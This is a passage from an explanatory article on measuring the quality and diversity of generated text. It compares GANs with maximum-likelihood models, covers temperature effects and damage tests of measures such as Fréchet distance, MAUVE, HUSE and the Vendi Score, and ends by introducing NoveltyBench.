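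Across temperatures, ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance than a maximum-likelihood model on news and Wikipedia text. But the maximum-likelihood model appeared more diverse on the language-model and reverse scores. Its perplexity on real news was also much better, at 42 against 154 for ScratchGAN.

Measures can rank the same samples differently because each is insensitive to different faults. For example, one generator might cover subjects in the right proportions but get a word wrong in most sentences, while another writes clean sentences but too many about sport. Sentence embeddings depend largely on what a sentence is about, so a Fréchet distance may rank the first generator higher. A language-model score includes every word, and one very improbable word can outweigh many good ones, so it may rank the second higher. The reverse score may also rank the second higher.

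Perplexity is another source of disagreement because it doesn't use samples. The gap between 154 and 42, which is 1.3 nats per word, would arise if ScratchGAN gave one real word in five a probability about 660 times lower than the other model did and matched it on the rest. Such a generator could still produce reasonable sentences with the words it uses.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conclude that ScratchGAN trades some local consistency, such as grammar, for slightly better global consistency. The scores fit that conclusion, but both kinds of score may be biased. They chose their best models by Fréchet distance, which could have helped the GAN if it was tuned more. They also note that scores computed with language models may favour generators trained as language models. ScratchGAN's lead in Fréchet distance is small, so it probably shows at most that the two kinds of generator are roughly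 equal in what their sentences are about.

*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) later reported a GAN that beat maximum likelihood along the whole curve of BLEU against Self-BLEU on the same news collection. The GAN started from T5, a model already trained on a large amount of text, so it was compared only with a maximum-likelihood version of T5. An ordinary GAN, trained on samples drawn at temperature 1, still lost to that version.

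Scialom and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary GANs to the discriminator. In a summarisation test, a discriminator trained on samples at a temperature of 1 gave the generator's most predictable outputs an average probability of 0.76 of being human, almost the same as the 0.79 it gave real human text, so it was a poor guide for the outputs that matter most in use. ColdGANs draw training samples at low temperatures and reweight them to correct for the change. The result is promising, but it rests on a curve with the same axes on which an incoherent 5-gram model scores nearly as well as real news. Human judges rated only generated questions, and found the GAN's more fluent than the maximum-likelihood model's (4.36 against 3.80 out of 5) but slightly less answerable.

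### Why more randomness may not add coverage

Caccia and colleagues saw no value in raising the maximum-likelihood model's temperature above 1, since its training already spreads probability widely. Developers often try it anyway to get more variety, but Verine and colleagues argue that this can reduce recall, the share of human text that the generator covers. At most points in a text, only a few words are acceptable, but softmax gives every word some probability, and a higher temperature shifts probability towards the unacceptable ones.

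A hypothetical generator shows how quickly errors build up. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and writes texts of 20 words. At each position, 100 words are acceptable, and people use them equally often. At a temperature of 1, the generator spreads 99% of its probability evenly over these 100 words and 1% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In the last column, a human text counts in full if the generator is at least a tenth as likely as people to produce it, and proportionally less if the generator's probability is lower.

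| Temperature | Chance of an unacceptable word at each position | Texts without an unacceptable word | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07% | 99% | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 82% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6% | 30% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

At temperature 1.5, the generator can still produce every human text, but it rarely produces any of them. Raising the temperature could not improve its recall because it already used the acceptable words evenly. If it had underused some of them, a higher temperature would have made those words more common, and recall could have risen before errors became frequent enough to lower it. Verine and colleagues prove that recall eventually falls in a simplified case of this kind.

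To check whether human text is as restricted as the theory assumes, they counted how many words made up most of a Llama 3 model's probability at the least predictable point in each text. For programming solutions, 0.03% of the vocabulary covered 90% of the probability, and 8% covered 99%. The corresponding figures for stories were 3.86% and 25%, so the assumption is safer for code than for fiction.

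Verine and colleagues then measured recall at different temperatures on three tasks. In one, a small model wrote multiplication problems with answers modulo 97, after training on data in which some digits were too rare. Recall rose with temperature, then dropped to zero. On programming problems and stories, it improved little or not at all before falling. For programming, they defined recall as the share of problems solved within 100 attempts minus the share solved in one. That result needs some caution, because a model that solved every problem on the first attempt would have a recall of zero.

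Their remedy is to train for recall first and lower the temperature afterwards if precision is too low. Ordinary training gives the negative log-probability of every word the same weight. One of their alternatives multiplies it by the model's probability for that word raised to the power 1 − α. With α = 1.4, a word with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 1.3 and a word with probability 0.01 gets 6.3, so training concentrates on words the model neglects. With α = 0.5 it does the opposite. Another alternative, λ-PR, ignores words that already have enough probability. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters that wrote stories at a temperature of 1:

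| Training method | Precision | Recall | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 8.9% | 0.104 |
| α = 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| α = 1.4 | 54.2% | 11.9% | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% | 0.096 |

λ-PR gained recall at almost no cost in precision, although MAUVE slightly preferred ordinary training. On simple programming problems, ordinary training reached its highest recall, 0.47, at a temperature of 1.6, with a precision of 0.20. Training with α = 1.4 gave 0.50 and 0.21 at a temperature of 1. These are modest gains, and Verine and colleagues report that the new methods can be less stable.

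Other experiments also suggest that temperature is a weak way to add variety. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, whereas people's ideas covered 28. At a temperature of 2, the output was often garbled. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a model trained for diversity wrote more varied stories at 0.8 than the ordinary model did at 1.2.

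The effect depends on the model, though. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models' outputs follow known probability distributions, found that higher temperatures improved the match for all three models in its temperature test, but slightly increased the deviation in the tails for the weakest model, probably because more of its outputs fell outside the permitted range. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations, variability at a temperature of 2 averaged 33.8 for a Mistral model but only 2.6 for a Qwen model, compared with 38.4 for people.

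### What a curve cannot settle

When two curves cross, the better generator depends on how much diversity the user needs. For example, Pynadath and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Duo and CANDI, and found that Duo had better generative perplexity when both were matched to the typical unigram entropy of real text, but CANDI had higher entropy when they were matched on perplexity.

Caccia and colleagues suggest using the area under the curve for anyone who needs a single number, but the area depends on the range of temperatures and on the scale of each axis. For instance, replacing a score with its logarithm could reverse the ranking of two crossing curves by area, although it would never change which curve is better at a given level of diversity.

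A sweep also has the faults of the measures it plots. Pynadath and colleagues found that three diffusion models had almost the same curves after 50,000 training steps as after a million. The curves alone don't show whether the models had stopped improving or whether perplexity and entropy are too crude to detect the improvement.

The sampling method matters too, because temperature is only one way to trade diversity for fidelity. Zhang and colleagues compared temperature with nucleus sampling and with top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely words at each step. They used the same GPT-2 model for all three and collected over 38,000 paired human ratings. The methods did about equally well at high entropy, but at low entropy nucleus sampling was best and temperature was worst. A temperature curve can therefore understate how well a model could write when diversity is low.

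Some commercial systems don't allow a temperature sweep. *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that one model accepts only the default temperature of 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores temperature and the settings for nucleus and top-k sampling. An evaluator can plot such a system only as a single point. If another generator's curve has a point that is better on both axes, that generator is better than the system at its only available setting. If the system's point lies beyond the other curve, the system is better at that level of diversity, but the evaluator can't tell whether it would also be better at others.

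## How the measures respond to damaged text and to human judgement

One way to check a measure is to damage human text in a known way and see whether the score gets worse. Another is to compare the score with people's ratings. Damage tests can cover both fidelity and diversity, because the tester chooses the damage, but ratings mostly cover fidelity.

### Lost topics, dropped words and swapped words

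Semeniuta and colleagues simulated mode collapse with MultiNLI, whose sentences have topic labels. They drew samples from only some of the topics and compared them with a reference set that covered every topic. As they removed more topics, the Fréchet distance rose steeply, and the reverse language-model score also got worse. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the loss, although researchers had adopted Self-BLEU to detect mode collapse.

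Every sample was a real sentence, so its phrases were as likely as before to occur in the reference set. Two real sentences on the same topic seldom share a run of four words, so the samples did not score as repetitive on Self-BLEU. The Fréchet distance gave similar results with three embedding networks.

To imitate poor writing, Semeniuta and colleagues deleted words at random or swapped them around. The Fréchet distance got much worse when many words were missing, but reacted less to swapped words. BLEU reacted more to swapped words than to missing ones. Counting word pairs in "a dog sleeps on the sofa" shows why. Deleting "sleeps" leaves three correct pairs and creates one new pair, "dog on". Swapping "dog" and "on" gives "a on sleeps dog the sofa", in which only one of the five pairs is correct.

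According to Semeniuta and colleagues, the Fréchet distance reacted weakly because of InferSent. For each coordinate, this network keeps only the largest value that any word in the sentence produces, so it may lose information about the words' positions. The reverse language-model score reacted to all three kinds of damage.

### Ratings of nine models

The same paper compared an ordinary language model with eight GANs. Raters saw 200 sentences from each model and judged from 1 to 5 whether each was grammatical and understandable, with three raters per sentence. Real sentences averaged 4.27. These are the results for three of the models:

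| Model | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, simplest version | 0.225 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
| Conv-LSTM GAN | 0.197 | 1.464 | 1.40 |

The language model and the Conv-LSTM GAN have nearly the same BLEU score, but the GAN produced sentences like "a little girl is wearing dogss". It did far worse than the language model on both Fréchet distance and human ratings.

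Raters slightly preferred SeqGAN to the language model, but the language model had the lower Fréchet distance. The difference in ratings could be chance, since the reported variation is ±0.22 for SeqGAN and ±0.08 for the language model. A real preference would also be compatible with the distances, because SeqGAN's worse reverse score suggests that its samples lacked variety. That would raise its Fréchet distance but not affect ratings of single sentences.

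The table shows how well each measure's ranking of all nine models matches the raters' ranking, based on the published averages. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Rank correlation, all nine models | Rank correlation without the two worst-rated models |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reverse language-model score | 0.87 | 0.75 |
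| Language-model score | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The language-model score probably does best because it measures nearly what the raters judged, the fluency of individual sentences. Its lead is not evidence of how well it measures diversity. The correlations are also rough, because the ratings of the best five models are within 0.3 of one another.

### Dialogue systems

Xiang and colleagues compared automatic measures with human ratings on six collections of dialogue. Besides the Fréchet distance, they tested a precision–recall score, which takes the best harmonic mean of precision and recall anywhere on the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues. They also included BERTScore, which matches the words of a reply to the most similar words in a reference reply, using embeddings. These are the rank correlations with overall quality:

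| Collection | BLEU | BERTScore (RoBERTa) | Precision–recall (RoBERTa) | Fréchet distance (BERT) | Fréchet distance (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, first set | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PersonaChat, second set | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| DailyDialog, first set | 0.445 | 0.855 | 0.591 | 0.564 | 0.891 |
| DailyDialog, second set | 0.595 | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.929 |
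| ConvAI2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.136 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.427 | 0.864 |

With RoBERTa embeddings, the Fréchet distance has an average correlation with human judgement of 0.91, compared with 0.46 for BLEU. With BERT embeddings its average is only 0.66, below BERTScore's 0.74, so much of its success depends on the network. Individual correlations mean little. For example, the first PersonaChat set has only four systems, so a random ranking would have a one in 24 chance of a perfect 1.000.

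People also rated separate aspects of the replies in the second DailyDialog set. The RoBERTa version of the Fréchet distance had a correlation of 0.976 with the ratings for relevance but only 0.429 with those for grammar, and no other measure had a higher correlation with grammar. So a developer whose system writes relevant but ungrammatical replies might not learn of the problem from any of these scores.

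### Mixing two human corpora

Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, devised a test that needs no raters. They drew 12 sets of 100 sentences from two collections of human-written sentences. The first set came entirely from one collection, the last entirely from the other, and the proportions changed in equal steps between them.

Nobody knows the true distance between two mixtures, but some distances must be larger than others. For example, the second and third mixtures should be closer than the first and fourth. Twelve mixtures allow 6,053 such comparisons. The table shows the share that each measure ordered correctly, where guessing would give about 0.5. The first pair of collections is banking queries and requests to a general assistant, and the second is flight-booking requests and questions from Yahoo.

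| Measure | Banking and general requests | Flight requests and Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| Word frequencies | 0.852 | 0.935 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| Density and coverage | 0.863 | 0.601 |
| Accuracy of a trained classifier | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Precision and recall | 0.688 | 0.467 |

Density and coverage did well on the first pair of collections but badly on the second, where precision and recall did worse than guessing. Kour and colleagues merged each pair of scores into one number, which may have hidden useful information. Another likely cause of the poor results is that flight requests are very alike while Yahoo questions vary widely, so spheres based on the distance to the nearest neighbours would be tiny for the flight requests and huge for the Yahoo questions.

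MAUVE was the most accurate on both pairs, but a simple comparison of word frequencies came close. The collections differ in subject and therefore in vocabulary, so the test is easy for a measure that counts words. And because people wrote all the sentences, the test cannot show whether a measure detects bad writing.

In a second experiment, Kour and colleagues trained GPT-2 on news headlines in steps of 1,000 and had it write new headlines after every step. These should have become gradually more like the real ones. Word frequencies tracked this improvement less well than the other measures. The Fréchet distance still distinguished generated headlines from real ones after many steps.

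Most of the measures needed about 1,000 texts from each corpus to come close to their final values. When one set was much larger than the other, MAUVE overstated how similar the corpora were, and the Fréchet distance understated it.

### Errors that MAUVE overlooks

He et al., whose tests of repetition and perplexity were described earlier, also tested MAUVE. They took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, used half as the reference and damaged the other half. A measure failed if damaged paragraphs did not score worse than intact ones, or if more damage did not lower the score further.

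One test damaged ten consecutive tokens, about 4% of a paragraph, by shuffling them or replacing them with random tokens. The test computed MAUVE with its usual network, GPT-2-large, and also with RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA, which was trained to spot words that another network had replaced.

| Damage | MAUVE, GPT-2-large | MAUVE, RoBERTa | MAUVE, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
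| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

When MAUVE uses GPT-2-large, ten random tokens at the start of a paragraph hardly change the score, but ten at the end bring it almost to its minimum. He et al. found that GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, so its state at the last token, which MAUVE uses, contains little about how the paragraph began.

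RoBERTa and ELECTRA detect damage anywhere in the text, but their scores are hard to interpret because a paragraph that is 96% intact scores almost the same as text with no resemblance to the reference. Kornhardt and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated the test and averaged GPT-2's states over all the tokens. MAUVE then responded to errors at the start, but its score reached its limit at low levels of damage, so it would be of little use for comparing two flawed generators.

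He and colleagues also swapped whole sentences within a paragraph, leaving the last one in place. The results were hard to follow, with one biography jumping between a man's arrest, his time in a prison hospital and the events that led to both. MAUVE failed this test with GPT-2-large and RoBERTa but passed it with ELECTRA. When they cut off the ends of paragraphs, the MAUVE score with GPT-2-large fell at the first cut and then stayed about the same as they removed more. MAUVE with GPT-2-large passed the tests that dropped random words or swapped neighbouring ones, as did GPT-2 perplexity.

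ELECTRA also agreed best with the human ratings that Pillutla and colleagues had collected. Its rank correlation with ratings of how sensible the text was reached 0.976, compared with 0.881 for both GPT-2-large and RoBERTa. This is weak support because there were only eight generators, but it is consistent with the damage tests. However, ELECTRA penalises missing articles and prepositions very heavily. Pimentel and colleagues had found that missing articles barely changed their cluster-based scores, so changing the network can make a measure too sensitive to an error that previously had little effect.

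### Nonsense that counts as diversity

Random words can get a perfect Self-BLEU, as an earlier example showed. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) studied how twelve diversity measures respond to such text. The main task was to write sentences about everyday situations from a few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple".

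A language model wrote four sentences for each group of words. Zhang and colleagues then made less varied sets by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others, and bad sets by asking for grammatical nonsense or shuffling words.

One of the measures was the Vendi Score, which estimates how many really different sentences a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every two sentences, divides it by the number of sentences and computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The basic score is

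Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

Four identical sentences score 1, four completely dissimilar ones score 4, and two pairs of identical sentences score 2. The table uses a variant that gives more weight to rare kinds of sentence but gives the same scores in these three cases. The table also includes Self-BLEU, subtracted from 100 so that higher means more diverse in every column, and the average dissimilarity of the sentence embeddings.

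| Set of four sentences | 100 − Self-BLEU-3 | Embedding dissimilarity | Vendi Score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.5 | 26.8 | 2.67 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other | 63.3 | 17.5 | 2.08 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 42.0 | 2.59 |
| Nouns shuffled within each sentence | 89.1 | 28.8 | 2.77 |
| All words shuffled within each sentence | 96.8 | 27.6 | 2.72 |

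All three measures correctly rated paraphrases as adding little variety. But shuffling the words, which adds no ideas, raised the Self-BLEU diversity score almost to its maximum. Shuffling barely changed the embedding measures, although grammatical nonsense raised embedding dissimilarity from 26.8 to 42.0. All twelve measures gave the low-quality sets higher average diversity scores than the high-quality ones.

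Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which of two sets was more diverse, and checked how often each measure matched its judgement. On good sets written by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU-3 matched 73.5% of the time and the Vendi Score 80.2%. On bad sets, Self-BLEU-3 matched only 27.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, while the Vendi Score matched 81.1%.

The figures for bad sets need some caution, because GPT-4o was instructed not to treat nonsense as real diversity. Zhang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of five people, who agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average. The comparison covered only 70 pairs of good sets, and the people agreed only moderately with one another. But the scores in the table don't depend on any judge.

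### Why readers do not notice mode collapse

Raters who see one text at a time can miss a lack of variety, and a simple formula shows why. If r(x) is the rating that people give to text x, a generator's average rating is

Σ P(x) · r(x)

The average human rating depends on how good each text is and how often the generator produces it, but not on whether the texts differ. A generator can therefore get the highest possible average by repeating its best text, as long as each rater sees only one copy.

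Asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote the text doesn't reveal a lack of diversity. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a case where people write every sentence in some set equally often. A judge who knows this set but not the generator can do no better than to call every sentence in it human. The judge is then wrong half the time, whether the generator is perfect or repeats one sentence from the set.

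Showing raters many samples together would reveal severe collapse, but milder cases would take a lot of reading. If a generator picks at random from 1,000 stock sentences, a rater would have to read about 38 samples for an even chance of seeing a repeat. Missing kinds of text are harder to notice. If 1% of human texts are recipes, a rater would have to read about 300 samples without finding one before chance became an unlikely explanation. A generator that produced recipes at the human rate would include none in 300 samples about 5% of the time.

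### HUSE: adding the generator's own probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues give the raters' judgements to a classifier that also knows how probable each text is under the generator. They call the result HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. It approximates the score of the ideal classifier from the beginning of this article, twice the lowest possible error rate at telling human from generated text. They prove that this score is

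L* = 1 − TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The ideal classifier labels a text human if Q(x) is greater than P(x), so it needs only these two numbers. Many generators provide P(x), and although Q(x) is unknown, people can judge whether a sentence is typical. On Reddit comments, the average judgement had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's frequency.

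The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect 100 human and 100 generated sentences, and have 20 crowd workers rate how typical each one is.
2. Compute log P(x) for each sentence and divide it by the sentence's length.
3. Treat the average rating and this log-probability as the coordinates of a point. Guess the source of each sentence from the 16 points nearest to it.
4. Multiply the share of wrong guesses by two.

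HUSE-Q repeats steps 3 and 4 with the ratings alone and so measures quality. The diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

Any drop from HUSE-Q to HUSE comes from knowing the generator's probabilities, which reveal the human sentences that it would hardly ever write.

The invented generator A writes flawless news but no fiction. Using ratings alone, the classifier cannot tell A's news from human text, so HUSE-Q is 1. When it is also given each text's probability under A, it can identify every human story as human, because those stories have a probability of zero. HUSE and HUSE-D are therefore both 0.5. Generator B, which garbles 99 texts in 100, would have a HUSE-Q of 0.01 and a HUSE-D of 1.

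Hashimoto and colleagues report these results:

| Task and generator | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
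| Story endings, copied from the training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines much better by human ratings alone, with HUSE-Q rising from 0.58 to 0.92. But HUSE fell by half because the model was now unlikely to produce many of the headlines that people write. For example, a journalist wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office" about the dismissal of a football team's president and general manager. At a temperature of 0.7, the model gave that headline an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs.

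The drop for chat replies, from 0.56 to 0.49, could be due to chance, because with 200 sentences a HUSE score near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06. Sampling error also explains how HUSE-D can exceed 1.

The last row is the most direct test of copying. For each story opening, a search program returned the most relevant ending from the training data. Raters found these endings more typical than the neural model's, but the classifier identified every one as the program's. The program always gives the same ending for the same opening, so the test combines copying with a complete lack of variety.

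HUSE is an upper bound on L*, because ratings can only approximate Q(x) and a classifier with less information can't beat the ideal one. Apart from sampling error, a low HUSE therefore proves that a generator's text differs from human text, but a generator with a high HUSE may still differ. The score also requires 4,000 ratings for each generator and setting, and Hashimoto and colleagues found that even 20 raters per sentence were too few for an accurate estimate on headlines. It can't be computed for generators without usable probabilities, such as most diffusion models.

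### An automatic version

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Discrepancy*, estimate the same distance without raters or probabilities. They train a neural network classifier to distinguish human sentences from generated ones and measure its accuracy, *a*, on new sentences. Their score is 2*a* − 1, where lower is better. It would equal the total variation distance if the classifier were ideal.

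Cai and colleagues tested the score on ten language models. Five were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and five used the newer design of GPT-2. The models in each group had trained on between 20% and 100% of a news corpus, and the researchers assumed that more training data made a better model. They repeated the experiment with a GPT-2 model in place of the human authors so that they could compute the true distances. The table shows how well each measure reproduced the expected order, with 1 for perfect agreement.

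| Measure | Five LSTMs, human news | Five GPT-2 models, human news | All ten, artificial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Language-model score | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Distributional discrepancy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The estimated distances ranked the models perfectly but were far too low. On the artificial news, the true distances were between 0.935 and 0.994, while the estimates were between 0.192 and 0.442. Even for the best model, an ideal classifier would have recognised the source of about 97% of the sentences, but the trained one recognised only 60%. The score may therefore mislead when this particular network recognises one generator's mistakes more easily than another's.

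The classifier would also miss copying, because Cai and colleagues train it on the same human sentences that the generator learned from. If a generator repeated those sentences at random, the same text would appear under both labels, and the classifier could do no better than chance.

### Which failures each measure detects

The table combines the damage tests with results from earlier sections. Most of the results for copied text come from Cífka et al. and Montahaei et al., who scored real training sentences as if a generator had written them. An empty cell means that no experiment described so far settles the question.

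| Measure | Lost topics | Dropped words | Shuffled words | Repetition within a text | Copied training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Missed (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Weak reaction (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Detected (Semeniuta and colleagues) | | Missed (Montahaei and colleagues) |
| Self-BLEU | Missed (Semeniuta and colleagues) | | Score improved (Zhang and colleagues) | Weak reaction (Pillutla and colleagues) | Missed (Montahaei and colleagues) |
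| Language-model score | | Detected (He and colleagues) | Detected (He and colleagues) | Score improved (He and colleagues) | Missed (Cífka and colleagues) |
| Reverse language-model score | Detected (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Detected (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Detected (Semeniuta and colleagues) | | Missed (Cífka and colleagues) |
| Fréchet distance | Detected (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Detected if many (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Weak reaction (Semeniuta and colleagues) | Detected (Franca and Tong) | Missed (Cífka and colleagues) |
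| Precision and recall | Detected (Le Bronnec and colleagues) | | | | |
| MAUVE with GPT-2-large | | Detected (He and colleagues) | Detected, but barely at the start of a text (He and colleagues) | Detected (Pillutla and colleagues) | |
| HUSE | | | | | Detected (Hashimoto and colleagues) |

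## Why no measure became the standard

Image researchers did settle on one measure, despite its known flaws. *The FID Lottery* (2026) calls the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) the "de facto arbiter" of image generation. Lee and Park (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, cite one study in which stronger distortion of the images improved FID. In another study they cite, tuning a setting to minimise FID could produce the worst individual images, as scored by a model of human preferences. The text versions of the Fréchet distance have much the same flaws, so flaws alone can't explain why none of them became a standard.

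### What image researchers shared

Papers that report FID normally use the Inception network and one of a few reference sets, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They usually generate 50,000 images. Text papers changed all three. The early text versions described above used four embedding networks and three formulas, and their corpora ranged from image captions to dialogue.

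The image recipe was less uniform than it looks, although sharing one must have helped. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient machine learning, reports that small details such as how a program shrinks images can change FID, and that values vary dramatically between software libraries and even between versions of one library. *The FID Lottery* trained several hundred image generators and found that retraining with a different random seed changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same network. It recommends treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, yet most papers report one number from one trained model.

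MAUVE came with default settings, but later papers changed the network, the text length and the number of reference texts, so its scores often can't be compared between papers.

Generative perplexity came closer to becoming a standard, at least among developers of diffusion language models. Many of them use the same training corpus and scorer, and the measure became routine even though repetitive text improves the score. Sharing a task and data seems to have mattered more than having a good measure.

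### Perplexity and the decline of text GANs

Researchers introduced FID for GANs that gave no usable probability for an image and so needed a measure based on samples. Most text generators were maximum-likelihood language models, which already had perplexity, an exact measure that takes little compute to calculate. If this explains the difference, sample-based scores should return wherever exact likelihoods are missing. That prediction holds up fairly well, as with diffusion language models.

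Text GANs needed sample-based measures most, but they did worse than maximum-likelihood models in the temperature comparisons and fell out of use. This can only be part of the explanation, because image researchers also moved on from GANs but kept using FID. The generators in *The FID Lottery* are not GANs, but their task is still to produce pictures like those in ImageNet, whereas the task of text generators has changed.

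### Chat models have a different target

Developers train a chat model to be helpful. If its answers had the same distribution as the answers people post online, it would be wrong or rude as often as those people are. A distance from human text would therefore give the model a worse score as it improved.

A comparison would also need many human answers to every prompt, because each prompt has its own distribution of possible answers. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) survey measures that need no human-written reference answers. They explain that even a few references are expensive to collect, and that it is hard to collect enough of them for dialogue and stories.

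Evaluators therefore turned to scoring individual answers. A benchmark can check whether an answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct, and people can vote on which of two answers to an open-ended request they prefer. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call human evaluation the gold standard but note that it is expensive and hard to reproduce. They describe measures of whole collections as considerably more coarse-grained than measures of single answers. Only two of the twelve embedding-based measures they list, MAUVE and the Fréchet BERT distance, score whole collections.

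Model judges are a cheaper substitute for human votes. The evaluator gives a language model the prompt and one or two answers, and asks for a score or a preference. Ito and colleagues report that small changes to the judge's instructions can change its verdict and that judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Many judges are also commercial models that change over time, so an old result may be impossible to reproduce.

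None of these methods detects a lack of variety if it scores only one answer per prompt. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to maximise a quality score. The share of its answers chosen by a model judge rose from 31.9% to 48.7% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and from 7.1% to 61.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. Judged by the quality scores alone, the training was a clear success, although, as described earlier, it more than halved the number of different answers.

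### The Vendi Score

If human text is no longer the target, an evaluator can still measure how much a model's answers differ from one another. The Vendi Score does this without a reference corpus. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where researchers express a population's diversity as an effective number of species.

The evaluator chooses how to measure similarity, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and any two are either identical (similarity 1) or completely different (similarity 0). The nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares of each distinct answer. If nine answers are the same and one is different, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is exp(0.325), or 1.38. The table compares this score with a more common measure, the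 average dissimilarity of two answers.

| Ten answers | Vendi Score | Average dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Two kinds, five of each | 2 | 0.56 |
| Five kinds, two of each | 5 | 0.89 |
| All different | 10 | 1 |

When a generator goes from giving five kinds of answer to ten, its Vendi Score doubles but the average dissimilarity between its answers hardly changes. Friedman and Dieng give this as one reason to prefer their score.

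The Vendi Score has no target value. If the similarity function only separates news, fiction and gibberish, a generator that writes half news and half gibberish scores 2, the same as human text that is half news and half fiction. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the score together with a measure of quality.

The Vendi Score did not become the standard for diversity either. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 diversity measures based on embeddings in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, and found some of the same confusion over names as with the Fréchet distances. For instance, "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another.

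Su and colleagues tested whether each measure could rank five datasets of 10,000 items by diversity. Across the datasets in each test, the number of topics increased, the topics became more evenly represented, or they became more unlike one another. Six measures did well in all three kinds of test on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as points in a network, had the highest average rank correlation with the right order, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of these measures, did worse than several others, and they advise against it. Using a different embedding network changed some of the results, including those for mean pairwise distance.

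### NoveltyBench

A similarity score varies by degrees as the wording changes, but someone asking for ideas may only care whether the next answer would be worth reading. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench* around this question, using 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers. They wrote or selected 100 of the prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts include requests for a capital city in Africa and for a riddle.

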